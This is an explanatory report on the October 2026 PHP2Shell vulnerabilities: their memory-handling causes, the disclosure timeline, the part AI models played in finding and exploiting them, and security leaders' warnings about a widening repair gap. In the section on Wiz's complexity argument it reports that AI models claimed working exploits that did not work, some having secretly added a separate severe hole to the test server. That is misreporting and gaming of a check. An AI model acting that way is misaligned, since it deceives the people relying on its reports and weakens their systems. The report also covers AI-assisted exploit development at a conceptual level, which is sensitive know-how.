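# Expert warnings after the October 2026 PHP disclosure that AI finds software flaws faster than people fix them

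## The two PHP flaws disclosed on 21 October 2026

On 21 October 2026 the developers of the programming language PHP released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell. PHP first appeared in the 1990s and runs on the servers of roughly 70% of websites. Researchers had shown how to exploit the flaws with the help of AI models, including OpenAI's. Security leaders then warned that AI tools would keep exposing basic weaknesses of the internet faster than people could repair them, and a column in the news outlet Semafor blamed human complacency. How accurate either claim is depends largely on what the flaws were, how long they had been there and who noticed them.

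### Requests, exploits and patches

To load a web page, a browser sends a request to the server that hosts the site. On many sites, the server passes the request to PHP, which runs the site's own program. That program fetches what it needs, such as a blog post from a database, then builds the page and sends it back. WordPress, Drupal and Joomla, three popular programs for managing websites, all run on PHP, as does MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia. A running copy of PHP, called a worker, handles one request, cleans up its memory and takes the next. Both flaws involved this cleanup going wrong when a request ended badly.

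A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner did not intend. To attack, someone needs an exploit, which is a working method or program for using the vulnerability, and many vulnerabilities go years without one. One of the worst things an exploit can allow is remote code execution (RCE), in which an outsider runs their own programs on someone else's computer over the network. Sabin (2026) explained in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code* that RCE on a web server would let an intruder take over the site, steal sensitive information and tamper with pages. Both PHP flaws allowed "unauthenticated" RCE, meaning that the attacker did not need a password.

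A patch is a change to software that removes a flaw. It protects a machine only once someone installs it there, and anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the flaw was. Finders therefore normally practise coordinated disclosure. They privately tell the program's maintainers (the people, often volunteers, who look after an open-source program and decide what goes into it), and everyone who knows keeps quiet until a patch is ready. Under the PHP project's rules, reports stay private until publication, and the finders then receive public credit. After the October release, OpenAI drew on the PHP case to set out a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds. The plan lets the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first, as Zorz (2026) reported in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*.

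### An out-of-memory flaw and a stale-state flaw

Each known vulnerability gets a number in a public catalogue called CVE. The PHP Foundation, the nonprofit that pays developers to work on the language, gives the official descriptions of CVE-2026-109618 and CVE-2026-109619 in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). They are called "the out-of-memory flaw" and "the stale-state flaw" here because these names are easier to tell apart than the numbers.

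The out-of-memory flaw, CVE-2026-109618, was in how PHP enforces its memory limit. The limit is 128 megabytes per request by default, and it prevents one request from using up the server's memory. Before the fix, when a request exceeded the limit, PHP immediately stopped the code that was running. *What the PHP2Shell rumors got wrong, from inside the PHP security team* (Daubois, 2026) explains that the interrupted code might already have given the rest of PHP access to a record without having filled it in. While cleaning up after the failed request, PHP would then treat the unfinished record's contents as valid. This left PHP working with corrupted memory, and an attacker who can control such corruption can sometimes take control of the whole program.

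The stale-state flaw, CVE-2026-109619, lets an error in one request affect the next. If a fatal error (one that ends a request outright) occurred at the wrong point, PHP could keep the address of memory that had belonged to that request. While handling its next request, the same worker could use that memory even though it had already been freed, a bug known as a use-after-free. By then the memory may hold something else, possibly something an attacker put there.

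The two flaws are closely related. Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues at Wiz, a security company owned by Google, trace everything they reported to the way PHP handled fatal errors, especially running out of memory. *PHP2Shell* (2026) counts four separate bugs under the two CVE numbers. One of the four did not run code but let an outsider read a worker's memory, which may contain passwords, access keys and other visitors' data. The Wiz researchers classify the bugs slightly differently from PHP. They place a bug in the tracking of file uploads under the out-of-memory number, while PHP's advisories, as Daubois reads them, cover that feature only under the stale-state number. Counts of "flaws" in press coverage need some care, because one CVE number can cover several bugs.

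Most break-ins through a website exploit the site's own program or an add-on to it, so an owner can avoid many of them by writing careful code and removing doubtful add-ons. Those precautions did not protect against PHP2Shell, because both flaws were in PHP's memory management and error handling, which nearly every request uses. In one common setup, where PHP runs inside the Apache web server through a component called mod_php, a request could trigger the out-of-memory flaw before any of the site's own code had run.

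The evidence was stronger for some kinds of server than for others. According to Barnes (2026), in *PHP Security Releases Fix Two Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*, the flaws affect every PHP installation that serves web requests, with the highest risk on mod_php. The finders achieved full remote code execution there with default settings. On PHP-FPM, a common alternative that runs PHP as a separate service, the Foundation confirmed remote code execution only through particular code in the site's application. For the stale-state flaw, the Foundation confirmed a use-after-free and a crashing worker, and the reporter demonstrated code execution against one real application on mod_php. Wiz described the vulnerabilities in its headline as "affecting 70% of the Internet", but that figure is the share of websites that use PHP, and nobody has shown that a working exploit existed for all of them.

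*PHP rushes out emergency patches for two critical bugs AI found first* (Constantin, 2026) reports that PHP rated each flaw 9.2 out of 10 on CVSS, the standard severity scale. Rumours the day before the release had put the score at 10. The project patched every line of PHP it still supported, in versions 8.5.12, 8.4.27, 8.3.36 and 8.2.35. It normally issues no patches for end-of-life versions, which include PHP 8.1 and everything older, but it published minimal source-code fixes for 7.4, 8.0 and 8.1 to help people who build PHP themselves. The advisory also listed settings that reduce the danger, but the project called updating "the only safe choice".

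The repair changed 390 files, Daubois reports, because code throughout PHP allocates memory, and any of it might have been partway through an operation when a request reached its memory limit. When a request exceeds the limit in the patched versions, PHP flags the overrun, lets the current step finish with its records complete, and ends the request at the next safe point instead of stopping immediately. If memory use keeps rising and reaches a second, higher limit, PHP shuts down the worker.

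The October patch was incomplete, although Tzadik and colleagues wrote on release day that it fixed the problem at its core and removed all variants. Two days later the PHP project advised users to keep upload tracking switched off, because an unusual combination of settings and application code still left what PHP's *News Archive* (2026) calls "an unlikely RCE vector". A further release on 19 November fixed 17 vulnerabilities, seven of them critical. Arghire (2026) reported in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* that the seven included an incomplete fix for PHP2Shell. Bar (2026), writing for Wiz in *phpAfterShell and Critical PHP RCE Vulnerabilities*, warned that the October stopgaps did not cover all of the new flaws. Servers still running an October version lack the November fixes.

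### How old the flaws are

Several ages are in circulation, and they measure different things.

The year 2004 comes from *A tale of two PHP remote vulnerabilities*, by Calif, the security firm that made the first report in 2026. It opens with Stefan Esser, then the best-known researcher of PHP's security, who in July 2004 published a different remote vulnerability connected with PHP's memory limit. Within days, a user called zor drew the developers' attention to it in a bug tracker entry, *PHP memory_limit remote vulnerability(includes 5.0.0)* (zor, 2004), which is now listed as closed. Calif starts there because the old flaw resembles the new one and because its researchers drew on Esser's work in deciding what to ask. The idea of attacking PHP through its memory limit dates from 2004, but none of these accounts shows that the 2026 flaws date from then too.

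At the other extreme, Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* has "a two-year-old bug" in its headline. PHP's developers had known of the first signs for two years, but the bug had been in the code for much longer.

The best evidence for the age of the out-of-memory flaw comes from Daubois, who found the same abrupt jump in the memory code of PHP 5.3, released in 2009. The mechanism is therefore at least 17 years old. Daubois had not seen anyone demonstrate an exploit on versions that old, and finding the mechanism there does not prove that the 2026 attacks would have worked against them. Decipher's *Critical PHP Flaws Disclosed, Patches Out Now* (2026) repeated an early claim that versions 5, 6, 7 and 8 were all vulnerable, which cannot be right as stated because PHP 6 was never released.

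According to Wiz, the oldest version with at least one of the stale-state flaw's four bugs is PHP 5.4, released in 2012. That version also introduced upload tracking, which probably explains why the flaw starts there. Another route to the flaw must be much newer, because the advisory's remedy for it is a setting that users need to change only on PHP 8.5, which was first released in late 2025.

Wiz's phrase "more than a decade" is accurate for the oldest parts of both flaws. Wiz also wrote "decades" in the summary of the same post, and Sabin repeated it, but the dated evidence does not go back that far.

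### From the 2024 audit to the October release

A PHP user came close to finding the out-of-memory flaw in 2020. Calif's write-up cites a bug report from that year in which the user noticed that long variables could exhaust PHP's memory and leave temporary files behind. The report had little effect. In 2024 PHP had its first outside security audit in years. The French firm Quarkslab carried it out for the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund, with money from the Sovereign Tech Fund, a German public programme (Bossuat, Loayza Meneses and colleagues, 2025). According to the document history in *PHP-SRC audit* (Loayza Meneses, Bossuat and colleagues, 2025), the auditors completed the first version of their report on 6 September 2024, and in February 2025 they removed the details of security issues until fixes were in place.

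Calif says the auditors themselves rediscovered the out-of-memory problem. The Foundation says a PHP developer on contract to it noticed the first signs while fixing something else that Quarkslab had reported. The Foundation's account is more likely to be correct, since the developer was working for it. The developers suspected the problem might be exploitable but found no concrete way to exploit it, and work on a fix stalled and restarted over many months before the summer of 2026. The dates below come from the Foundation, Calif and Daubois.

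| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2024 | Quarkslab audits PHP; a PHP developer notices the first signs of the out-of-memory flaw |
| 30 July 2026 | Calif begins its own audit |
| About 1 August | Calif finds its first route into the flaw |
| 11 August | Calif reports remote code execution; OpenAI independently reports the same root cause |
| 24 August | Wiz reports further ways to attack |
| 18 September | OpenAI reports more of them |
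| 25 September | PHP's developers open the proposed fix for internal review |
| 18 October | They complete the final version of the fix |
| 20 October | Details leak, and the project gives advance notice of a release |
| 21 October, 14:00 UTC | PHP publishes the patched versions, a day earlier than planned |

The leak disrupted an orderly release, and attempted attacks began almost at once. The European Union's cyber agency, CERT-EU, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre advised organisations to take systems offline, Constantin reported. Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that hundreds of company and government websites did so on the Wednesday of the release. Certain Wikipedia services and the message board 4chan also went down until their operators could patch, according to Sabin. Many sites had gone offline as a precaution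 before the patch was released, according to Krazit (2026) in *How the security community found the PHP flaws*.

### Who found what, and the part AI played

News reports differ on whether AI found one flaw or both. Sabin credits OpenAI's model with helping to discover one, while according to Constantin's headline, AI found two. The finders' statements mostly resolve the discrepancy.

Calif was working under Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that gives open-source projects access to the company's restricted cybersecurity models and that paid for the PHP audit. On 11 August, Calif researcher Ryan A reported a remote code execution flaw that the Foundation calls "unconditional". Its root cause was the out-of-memory problem from 2024. *Patch the Planet*, OpenAI's announcement of 21 October, claims only that Calif identified "a critical flaw", singular, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's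 own researchers found the same root cause separately and reported it on the same day as Calif. Krazit writes that OpenAI and Wiz "verified" Calif's discovery, but this understates their role, since the Foundation describes OpenAI's report as independent and OpenAI says the same of Wiz's.

Wiz is the only finder that OpenAI credits with discovering and reporting both vulnerabilities, and Wiz's four bugs span both CVE numbers. According to Constantin, its researchers used their own tool, Wiz Atlas, along with Google's Gemini 4 Argon and, again, GPT-5.6 Sol. AI models therefore helped find both flaws. OpenAI promotes only the out-of-memory flaw as a discovery of its programme, and the clearest credit for the stale-state flaw goes to Wiz and the mix of models it used. Calif names itself, OpenAI and Wiz as joint discoverers of both flaws, without specifying who found which.

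The sources leave two questions about who found the flaws. Greig reported that Calif, on social media, credited another researcher, whom Greig does not name, with first discovering the vulnerability and developing an exploit. The advisory for the out-of-memory flaw, which Daubois dates to 27 August, credits four accounts, two of which have abbreviations for Wiz and OpenAI in their names. Constantin describes the credit as shared among Calif, Wiz and OpenAI, so either one of those organisations has two people on the list or the list includes somebody from outside them. Greig also lists the security firm Trail of Bits among those who found the same vulnerabilities, but the Foundation, which received the reports, mentions only that the firm has been auditing PHP more recently. On that evidence, Trail of Bits should not count as a discoverer.

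A human developer noticed that something was wrong in 2024, before any of the AI-assisted finders, but for two years nobody had proved that an attacker could exploit it. AI models helped supply that proof quickly. Calif reported remote code execution twelve days after starting its audit, and Wiz gives AI most credit for making a very intricate exploit practical to build.

Calif is less enthusiastic about AI than its sponsor. Constantin reported that it used only generally available models and no special tooling, and that it considered its knowledge of PHP's history more important than the choice of model. It had not expected to find anything critical, because so many others had already gone over PHP with AI. The Foundation had arranged a scan with Anthropic's Claude Mythos earlier in the year. Calif's first result came within days, once its researchers had asked the model questions that grew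 out of Esser's 2004 work.

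## What the security leaders warned

The most widely quoted warning after the PHP release came from Matthew Prince, chief executive of Cloudflare, whose network sits between a large share of the world's websites and their visitors. Prince told Reuters that Cloudflare already knew of "a bunch of additional severe vulnerabilities" in other critical software, according to TechSpot's *AI will keep uncovering critical software flaws for years, says Cloudflare CEO* (2026). He compared the flaws to PHP's but did not name the programs. He also predicted that for "a couple years", "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling", a forecast that had appeared in PC Gamer's *'Every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling'* by 23 October.

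Outsiders cannot check Prince's statement because it names neither the flaws nor the programs, but he is well placed to make it. He says Cloudflare often hears of flaws early because so much of the internet runs through its network (Nolan, 2026, *‘This isn’t over’*). It heard early about PHP2Shell, and had already switched on its protections when it announced them at 13:56 UTC on 21 October, four minutes before PHP published the patches (Cloudflare, 2026). A later case also fits the forecast. On 17 November Calif, which made the first PHP report, announced that it had found a critical flaw in Java, a language that about 90% of Fortune 500 companies use (Landymore, 2026, *AI Is Breaking the Entire Structure of Software That Powers the World*). It is not known whether Java was among the programs Prince had in mind.

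Prince also has a financial interest in the subject. Cloudflare sells a web application firewall, which blocks incoming requests that look like attacks. It can protect a site whose owner has not yet installed a patch, so it is worth more when patches arrive slowly. Cloudflare launched a set of security products in *Adaptive application security for the AI era* (2026), three weeks before the PHP release. In a company announcement that City AM carried, Prince promoted another product, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Cyber, as an alternative to "chasing patches one vulnerability at a time". MarketWatch's *Cloudflare's stock mounts a big comeback after fastest sales surge* (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue grew 39%, attributed the growth to demand for AI security, and reported that the share price rose more than 15% after hours. The PHP scare cannot explain those sales, because the quarter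 ended three weeks before the disclosure.

By December Prince sounded more cheerful, but he was still forecasting a bad period that would end. He told Nolan to expect "two years of pretty scary disclosures" as old flaws came to light and developers fixed them. He added that models such as Anthropic's Mythos would eventually find all the flaws, and that "software is getting safer".

### Other warnings in October

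Michael Daniel told the news agency AFP that the PHP episode was the start of "a pretty chaotic period" and predicted a flood of both vulnerabilities and patches. The interview appeared on 25 October in New Vision's *'Tech debt coming due'* (2026). Daniel coordinated cybersecurity policy in Barack Obama's White House and now runs the Cyber Threat Alliance, a non-profit through which security companies share information about attacks. Its members sell security products, so he has an indirect interest.

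Daniel's explanation is mostly financial. He says organisations keep old software for as long as they can because the risk never shows up in their accounts. He calls this risk "tech debt" and thinks AI has forced organisations to face it all at once. He also cites Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director of the US National Security Agency, who likens the process to a cleansing forest fire that burns through old software.

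Daniel was more specific about attackers than the others who gave warnings in October. He said attackers have historically exploited 5 or 6% of known vulnerabilities, and he saw no sign of that share rising. A public demonstration of an attack used to take a month or two to appear, and criminals needed another month or two to add it to their toolkits. Daniel said each step now takes hours or days. Even if the share holds steady, attackers will exploit more vulnerabilities as more are found, since 5% of 1,000 is 50 and 5% of 4,000 is 200. The total would stay flat only if attackers ignored most of the additional flaws. They can easily ignore some, because Daniel also said that many AI-generated reports describe flaws that are not real or are in software not exposed to the internet.

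*A.I. Has Made It Easy to Brute Force the Internet* (Heer, 2026) reproduces two blunter posts by Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, from an article by Jason Koebler of 404 Media. In one, Green compared the moment to the part of a zombie film where people throw whatever they can find in the zombies' path. In the other, he wrote that "the whole Internet is dry tinder" and that the only reason it had not caught fire was that teenagers had yet to find the matches. Green works for a university rather than a security vendor, but his posts contain no figures or argument. Koebler notes that they came before the PHP disclosure, so they were not a response to it.

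Complicated code used to be partly protected because few people had the skill and patience to take it apart. Wiz concluded from the flaws it had reported that complexity "may no longer provide a meaningful barrier", according to TechSpot. Wiz sells protection against such attacks, and its parent company, Google, sells one of the models Wiz used. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group with no such product, was just as worried. It estimated that nearly a quarter of all known security issues had come to light in 2026, TechSpot reported.

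Several journalists wrote about the people who repair software. The Week's *PHP* (2026), a digest of press comment, quotes a Guardian column by Chris Stokel-Walker, who wrote that safety would take "more than a handful of exhausted developers". Siew (2026), in *More flaws like PHP issue will emerge*, expected further cases for the same reason and compared PHP with Log4j, a server-logging component whose volunteer maintainers had to rush out a repair in 2021 after a flaw in it exposed millions of machines. In Semafor's *Human complacency creates the AI age’s biggest problems*, Albergotti (2026) laid the blame on people.

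### The same warning before PHP

American and British officials shared a panel on 5 August 2026 at Black Hat, one of several security conferences held in Las Vegas every August. The panel took place eleven weeks before the PHP release and six days before Calif's first report to PHP, so the officials almost certainly did not have PHP in mind.

Michael Duffy, the acting chief information security officer of the US federal government, told the audience that vulnerabilities awaiting repair were piling up "higher than they've ever been stacked before". Miller (2026), in *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*, also quotes Jonathon Ellison, director of national resilience at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). Ellison expected AI to improve threat detection eventually, after "a really, really rocky road", and blamed the growing backlog on years of underinvestment.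 Neither man sells a security product, though an official who complains of underinvestment may want a bigger budget. Duffy's statement is better evidence than a forecast because it describes a backlog that his own office has to deal with.

Similar warnings had appeared months before the October disclosure. In March, three security leaders told the trade publication CyberScoop in a joint warning that AI was finding bugs faster than anyone could fix them, and that they expected a "perfect storm" that would favour attackers (Otto, 2026, *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'*). They were Kevin Mandia, who founded the security firm Mandiant; Morgan Adamski, a former executive director of US Cyber Command; and Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who has also founded a security company. In April, the technology writer Anil Dash argued that criminals were searching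 shared code with the same models as everyone else (Dash, 2026). In May, the NCSC told organisations to prepare for a "patch wave", which eWeek describes as a rush of critical updates to every layer of computing at once (*‘Patch Wave’ Warning*, 2026).

Stuff (2026) also reported in May that Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, said he had found more bugs in a couple of weeks than in the rest of his life. Anthropic makes the model he used, so his claim was partly an advertisement, but he was also describing work he had done himself.

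These dates count in the warning's favour because it was made before the PHP disclosure, which matched its prediction. But the match is weaker evidence than it seems, because severe flaws in shared software, such as Log4j, turned up before AI could find them. Anyone who predicts another within a year or so will probably be right. Prince's forecast of an alarm every week is a more useful test because it could much more easily be proved wrong.

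The specialists did not all agree, either. In September, Johnson (2026) reported in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* that some experts thought well-established security controls and policy choices could largely contain the danger from AI hacking. They were objecting to talk of catastrophe, and their view is compatible with expecting a great many new flaws.

### Four different claims

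Coverage of the warnings tends to run four claims together:

- **More flaws:** AI will bring more flaws like PHP's to light.
- **Shared software:** those flaws will lie in basic programs that much of the internet has in common.
- **Outpacing:** they will appear faster than people fix them.
- **Profit:** attackers will gain from them.

Each claim can be true without the next. For example, maintainers might receive ten times as many reports and still fix every one promptly, or a backlog might grow for years while attackers keep using stolen passwords instead of exploiting the unfixed flaws. The speakers also differ in how far down the list they go.

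| Speaker | More flaws | Shared software | Outpacing | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandia, Adamski and Stamos (March) | Yes | Not specified | Yes | Yes, over about two years |
| NCSC (May) | Yes | Yes, at every layer | Doubts that patching can cope | Not the main point |
| Duffy (August) | Yes | Not specified | Yes, with a record backlog | Not addressed |
| Green (before the PHP release) | Implied | Yes, "the whole Internet" | Implied | Once attackers catch on |
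| Prince (October and December) | Yes | Yes, "critical software" | Not stated | Reports attempts |
| Daniel (October) | Yes | Old software in general | In installing patches | Same share of flaws, but faster |

Nearly all the security leaders agree that more flaws are coming. Fewer make the warning's central claim, that AI will find flaws faster than people fix them, and the plainest versions of it date from March and August. Prince never says this in the remarks that TechSpot and Nolan published, and in December he expected developers to fix the flaws. Daniel worries that companies will not install patches in time. He said most businesses used to test a patch exhaustively because they would accept no risk of breaking anything, but the delay is now too dangerous. If a patch has a 1% chance of causing trouble and an attack could cost $50 million, installing the patch quickly starts to look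 like the better choice.

The October evidence on whether attackers profited covered only exploit attempts. Prince posted on the night of the release that Cloudflare had seen millions of them, according to CNA's *Cloudflare sees millions of exploit attempts after PHP disclosure* (2026). The number shows attackers moved quickly, but one automated scanner can make thousands of attempts, and attackers earn nothing from those a firewall blocks. In the BBC commentary that The Week excerpted, Zoe Kleinman compared PHP to an unexploded bomb, with no incidents reported at that point.

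### The warning as an argument

None of the speakers sets out the full reasoning. Assembled from their separate remarks, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. AI makes it much cheaper to find flaws and to turn them into working exploits.
2. The capacity to write fixes does not grow as fast.
3. Released fixes reach the machines that need them slowly.
4. Attackers have tools similar to those of defenders.

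This widens the repair gap, the difference between how fast people find serious flaws and how fast they fix them and install the fixes.

When flaws are easy to find, a gap opens if either writing fixes or installing them lags behind. A critic who accepts premise 1 therefore has to reject both premises 2 and 3 to avoid the conclusion. Premise 4 doesn't affect the size of the gap, but it matters because an unrepaired flaw does little harm if no attacker can find or use it.

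Premise 3 also matters more than it first appears to, because even constant delays become more dangerous as flaws multiply. Suppose a server's software receives two serious fixes a month and its owner installs each one 30 days after release. On average, the server then has two known, unrepaired holes, because the average number open equals the rate of arrival multiplied by the delay. If the rate rises to eight fixes a month and the delay stays the same, the server has eight. To get back to two, the owner would have to cut the delay to about a week. Installing several patches together saves labour but does not shorten the time each hole stays open.

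The argument makes claims that people can measure, so it is possible to say what would count against it.

Premise 1 would fail if the extra discoveries were mostly noise, or if finding and confirming a serious flaw in well-studied software still took as much expert labour as before. Daniel's remark about flaws that aren't real is a reason to count confirmed vulnerabilities instead of reports. Calif thinks its knowledge of PHP's history mattered more than its choice of model, which suggests another possible limit. If good results still depend on scarce specialists, discovery gets easier mainly for them.

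Premise 2 would be false if reports multiplied while the time from private report to released patch and the number of reports still waiting both held steady. That could happen, since models that find flaws can also help write repairs. PHP's response looks slow, with the patched release coming 71 days after Calif's report. Siew puts the PHP Foundation's staff at one full-time employee and 14 mostly part-time contractors. But PHP's repair was too sprawling to show how long ordinary ones take.

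Researchers can test premise 3 by scanning the internet to count how many servers still run vulnerable versions a day, a week and a month after a release. "Slowly" here means slowly compared with attackers. A week was quick when exploits took months to spread, but on Daniel's figures it is now too long. The premise would fail if automatic updates reached most exposed servers before working exploits did. Firewalls such as Cloudflare's complicate the count because they can partly protect unpatched servers. If Prince's products work as he advertises, slow patching does less damage than his warning implies.

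A lasting lead for defenders would be evidence against premise 4. AI companies have tried to give defenders that lead by restricting access to their models, and Anthropic at first offered Mythos only to selected companies, Stuff reported. But Calif used generally available models on PHP, which suggests that the restrictions would not have kept a skilled attacker from finding the same flaw. Criminals use AI in real intrusions. In December Microsoft linked a tool called CyberStrikeAI to a break-in at an internet provider, where the intruders compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). This case shows that attackers have capable tools, but showing that they are gaining from the gap would require comparing the number of successful break-ins through newly disclosed flaws with the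 numbers from earlier years.

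## How AI cut the cost of finding and exploiting flaws

A security researcher can find a flaw in an afternoon and then spend months trying to exploit it without success. The experts' first premise is that AI has made both tasks much cheaper. The evidence for this is strong, though much of it comes from companies that sell AI models or services built on them.

### Reading, fuzzing and agents

Before AI models could help, researchers mostly found flaws in two ways. In the first, an expert in the programming language read the code, looking for an assumption that an attacker could make false. For example, a program might set aside memory for a 50-letter name and never check how many letters arrive. Reading can catch very subtle mistakes, but it is slow, and readers tend to find only the kinds of mistake they think to look for.

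The other way was fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program random or malformed input, often millions of times, until it crashes. Fuzzing takes little work once it is running. But a crash only shows that an input broke the program, and someone still has to work out why and whether it matters. Random input also rarely triggers a flaw that needs several unlikely conditions at once.

Mihail Kirov, one of five people who audited PHP for Quarkslab in 2024, describes the work in Tolmo's *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*. Over 57 days, the team read parts of PHP line by line and built test requests by hand. They did not fuzz, because setting up the tools would have taken too long. Kirov reported two problems in the part of PHP that later produced PHP2Shell. The team wrote one up as a denial of service, meaning an attacker could crash the server but not take it over.

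Kirov gives two reasons why his team stopped there. They tested on PHP-FPM, which kills the affected process after the crash, so they never saw the more serious damage. They also chose to measure how reliably an attacker could crash the server, and did not examine what the interrupted work had left in memory. Kirov now works for Tolmo, which sells AI agents for security testing, so he has a reason to play up what AI can do, though most of his account is about what his own team missed.

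An AI agent is a language model that can use tools and act on the results. To find flaws, it reads some code, guesses where an assumption might fail, writes a test, runs it and revises the guess. Unlike fuzzing, it bases each attempt on the code and the result of the previous attempt. A human expert works in roughly the same way, and the main difference is price, since a company can run hundreds of agents overnight on different parts of a program.

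Models could find some flaws even without the testing. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899*, Heelan describes how OpenAI's o3 model found an unknown flaw in Linux's file-sharing code by reading it, without using any tools. Heelan had already audited that code and found other bugs in it, so an expert had chosen where to look.

### Finding, proving and adapting

The claim that "AI found the PHP flaws" can mean that a model discovered an unknown flaw, helped prove that a suspected flaw was exploitable, or adapted a working exploit to new targets. News reports mostly described the discovery. The finders' own accounts contain better evidence of the other two uses.

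**Finding an unknown flaw.** PHP is a mixed example. Its developers had suspected the out-of-memory flaw since 2024, so Calif and OpenAI only rediscovered it. The stale-state flaw is a better example because, in Greig's account, the earlier signs the PHP Foundation described concern only the out-of-memory flaw.

In a cleaner test, Adam Kues of the security firm Searchlight Cyber had OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra search WordPress's code for a way to break in without a password. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT*, Kues deleted the code's version history so that the model could not use it, then told the model to run up to four agents for at least six hours. It reported a serious flaw. In Searchlight Cyber's account, Kues writes that he did not quite believe this, because WordPress is among the most hardened targets and had had no meaningful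 flaw of that type this decade. He checked, and the flaw was real and exploitable on a standard installation with no add-ons.

Calif had also found an old flaw in PHP itself before the August reports. *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., May 2026) describes a bug present since version 5.1, which Calif found by pairing AI models with its own specialists. It was much less dangerous than PHP2Shell because the exploit was local, so an attacker first needed some access to the machine.

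For PHP, AI made the most difference in proving that a flaw is exploitable, the step that had held up its developers for two years. About two days into its audit, Calif had the first pieces of an attack on WordPress. It then looked for better routes and found two more, which gave it reliable exploits for both mod_php and PHP-FPM. It took twelve days to report a full attack, which is presumably the "two weeks" in Tom's Hardware's headline.

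Twelve days understates the work, however. Calif had searched PHP earlier in the year for remaining memory bugs of an older kind and found none that an attacker could exploit by default. It had also hired Stefan Esser, whose 2004 research suggested what to ask this time. Kirov thinks the 2024 auditors lacked an exploit developer's habit of asking what a crash leaves behind. So a person supplied the decisive question, and the model made it quick to follow up. Constantin quotes Calif as saying that no model can find "all bugs" from simple prompts, "at least for now".

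Even so, Kirov counts three teams, including Calif, that independently turned the same defect into a working attack within six weeks, after it had been in PHP for at least 17 years. The teams were not completely independent, since Calif and Wiz both used GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI was paying for Calif's audit. But one expert's luck cannot explain all three attacks, because Wiz also succeeded and, as far as anyone has said, had neither Esser nor OpenAI's sponsorship.

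This kind of work used to be rare. Esser considered his exploit for the 2004 flaw too dangerous to publish, and Calif recalls that only two commercial firms, Core and Immunity, later built their own. The other exploits in circulation were fakes designed to break into the computer of whoever ran them.

**Adapting an exploit to other targets.** An exploit that corrupts memory depends on what is stored where, which differs between applications, so one that takes over WordPress may only crash Drupal. Adapting it used to take days of trial and error for each target. Tzadik and colleagues at Wiz say that AI let them develop and adapt working exploits for several applications "in hours". They showed that one of their bugs gave control of WordPress, Drupal and Joomla without a password, and they used a second bug against Drupal and a third against WordPress.

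Wiz picked those applications, so the demonstrations do not show that every PHP site could be compromised as easily. *The WordPress Chain Massacre* (Ryan A., 2026) describes a related case, in which Calif started from the access that Kues's WordPress flaw provides and extended it to control of the whole server. Ryan A. estimates that this would usually take a skilled person a few weeks. With OpenAI's coding agent Codex, it took under an hour. If "a few weeks" means three working weeks, or 120 hours, the work was more than 100 times faster. The estimate comes from one specialist, but even if it is five times too high, the work was still more than 20 times faster.

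### Wiz's argument about complexity

Wiz concludes that complexity may no longer protect code because AI lowers the cost of an attack. Large programs contain many bugs that look harmless because exploiting them takes a long series of awkward steps. At each step, an attacker has to guess what is in memory, try something, crash the program, study the result and try again. Wiz describes the PHP attack as "at the edge of what human researchers could practically achieve". Once a model can make these attempts cheaply, the number of steps is no longer a good reason to expect that a bug will go unexploited.

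PHP's developers had relied on the older view. In a statement quoted by Greig, the Foundation said that "the lack of a known path to remote code execution" helped to stall the repair for months. The Foundation also cited a shortage of developers who knew that part of PHP and disagreement over which fix would do the least damage. Kirov defends the decision as reasonable triage (checking incoming reports to decide which flaws are real, how serious they are and who should fix them). A small team with a long list of bugs naturally starts with those that someone has shown to be dangerous.

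If Wiz is right, that method of sorting no longer works. Every old project has crash reports that it set aside because nobody had managed to exploit the bugs behind them, but that reflected how hard exploits used to be to write. Maintainers would have to review those reports again, so the amount of serious work would grow even if AI never found another new flaw. The October warnings focused on new discoveries and mostly overlooked this.

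There is a good case that AI did not make the PHP flaw easy to exploit. Taylor (2026) argued this on the day of the release, in *There isn't an easy exploit for this PHP vulnerability*. Press reports had given the impression that any attacker could take over any of millions of PHP servers with a few web requests, as Pavur (2026) summarises them in *Observations from Running stealmybitcoin.com*. Ten hours after the news broke, Taylor wrote, the code-sharing site GitHub held thousands of supposed exploits that did not work against a standard PHP server. Many people had asked a model for an exploit and believed its report of success. In some cases the model had added a separate, severe hole to the test server, and the "exploit" worked only because of that hole. By contrast, attackers were doing damage with Heartbleed in 2014 and the Log4j flaw in 2021 almost as soon as the flaws made the news,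 without help from AI.

Taylor probably did not test thousands of programs, and ten hours is a short time, but the observation is compatible with Wiz's. The Wiz team had weeks, inside knowledge of the flaw and the skill to tell a real exploit from a fake one. The people posting on GitHub had the same kind of model and, by Taylor's account, little idea of what it was doing. Complexity seems to protect software much less than it used to against experts with AI, while still stopping many amateurs with AI, at least for the first day. Ryan A. made a similar point in the subtitle of an August post, "You can outsource the hacking, but not the understanding."

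It is unclear how long amateurs will remain at a disadvantage. Anthropic says people without expertise can already use its model Mythos Preview to find and exploit sophisticated flaws.

Wiz's argument also has a limit that favours defenders, because cheap attempts help only when an attack is difficult rather than impossible. On a route that the October patch closes, for example, there is no half-written record to exploit, however many times a model tries. Defences that only add work for the attacker have become weaker, so removing whole classes of bug is now more worthwhile.

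### What large scans found and what they cost

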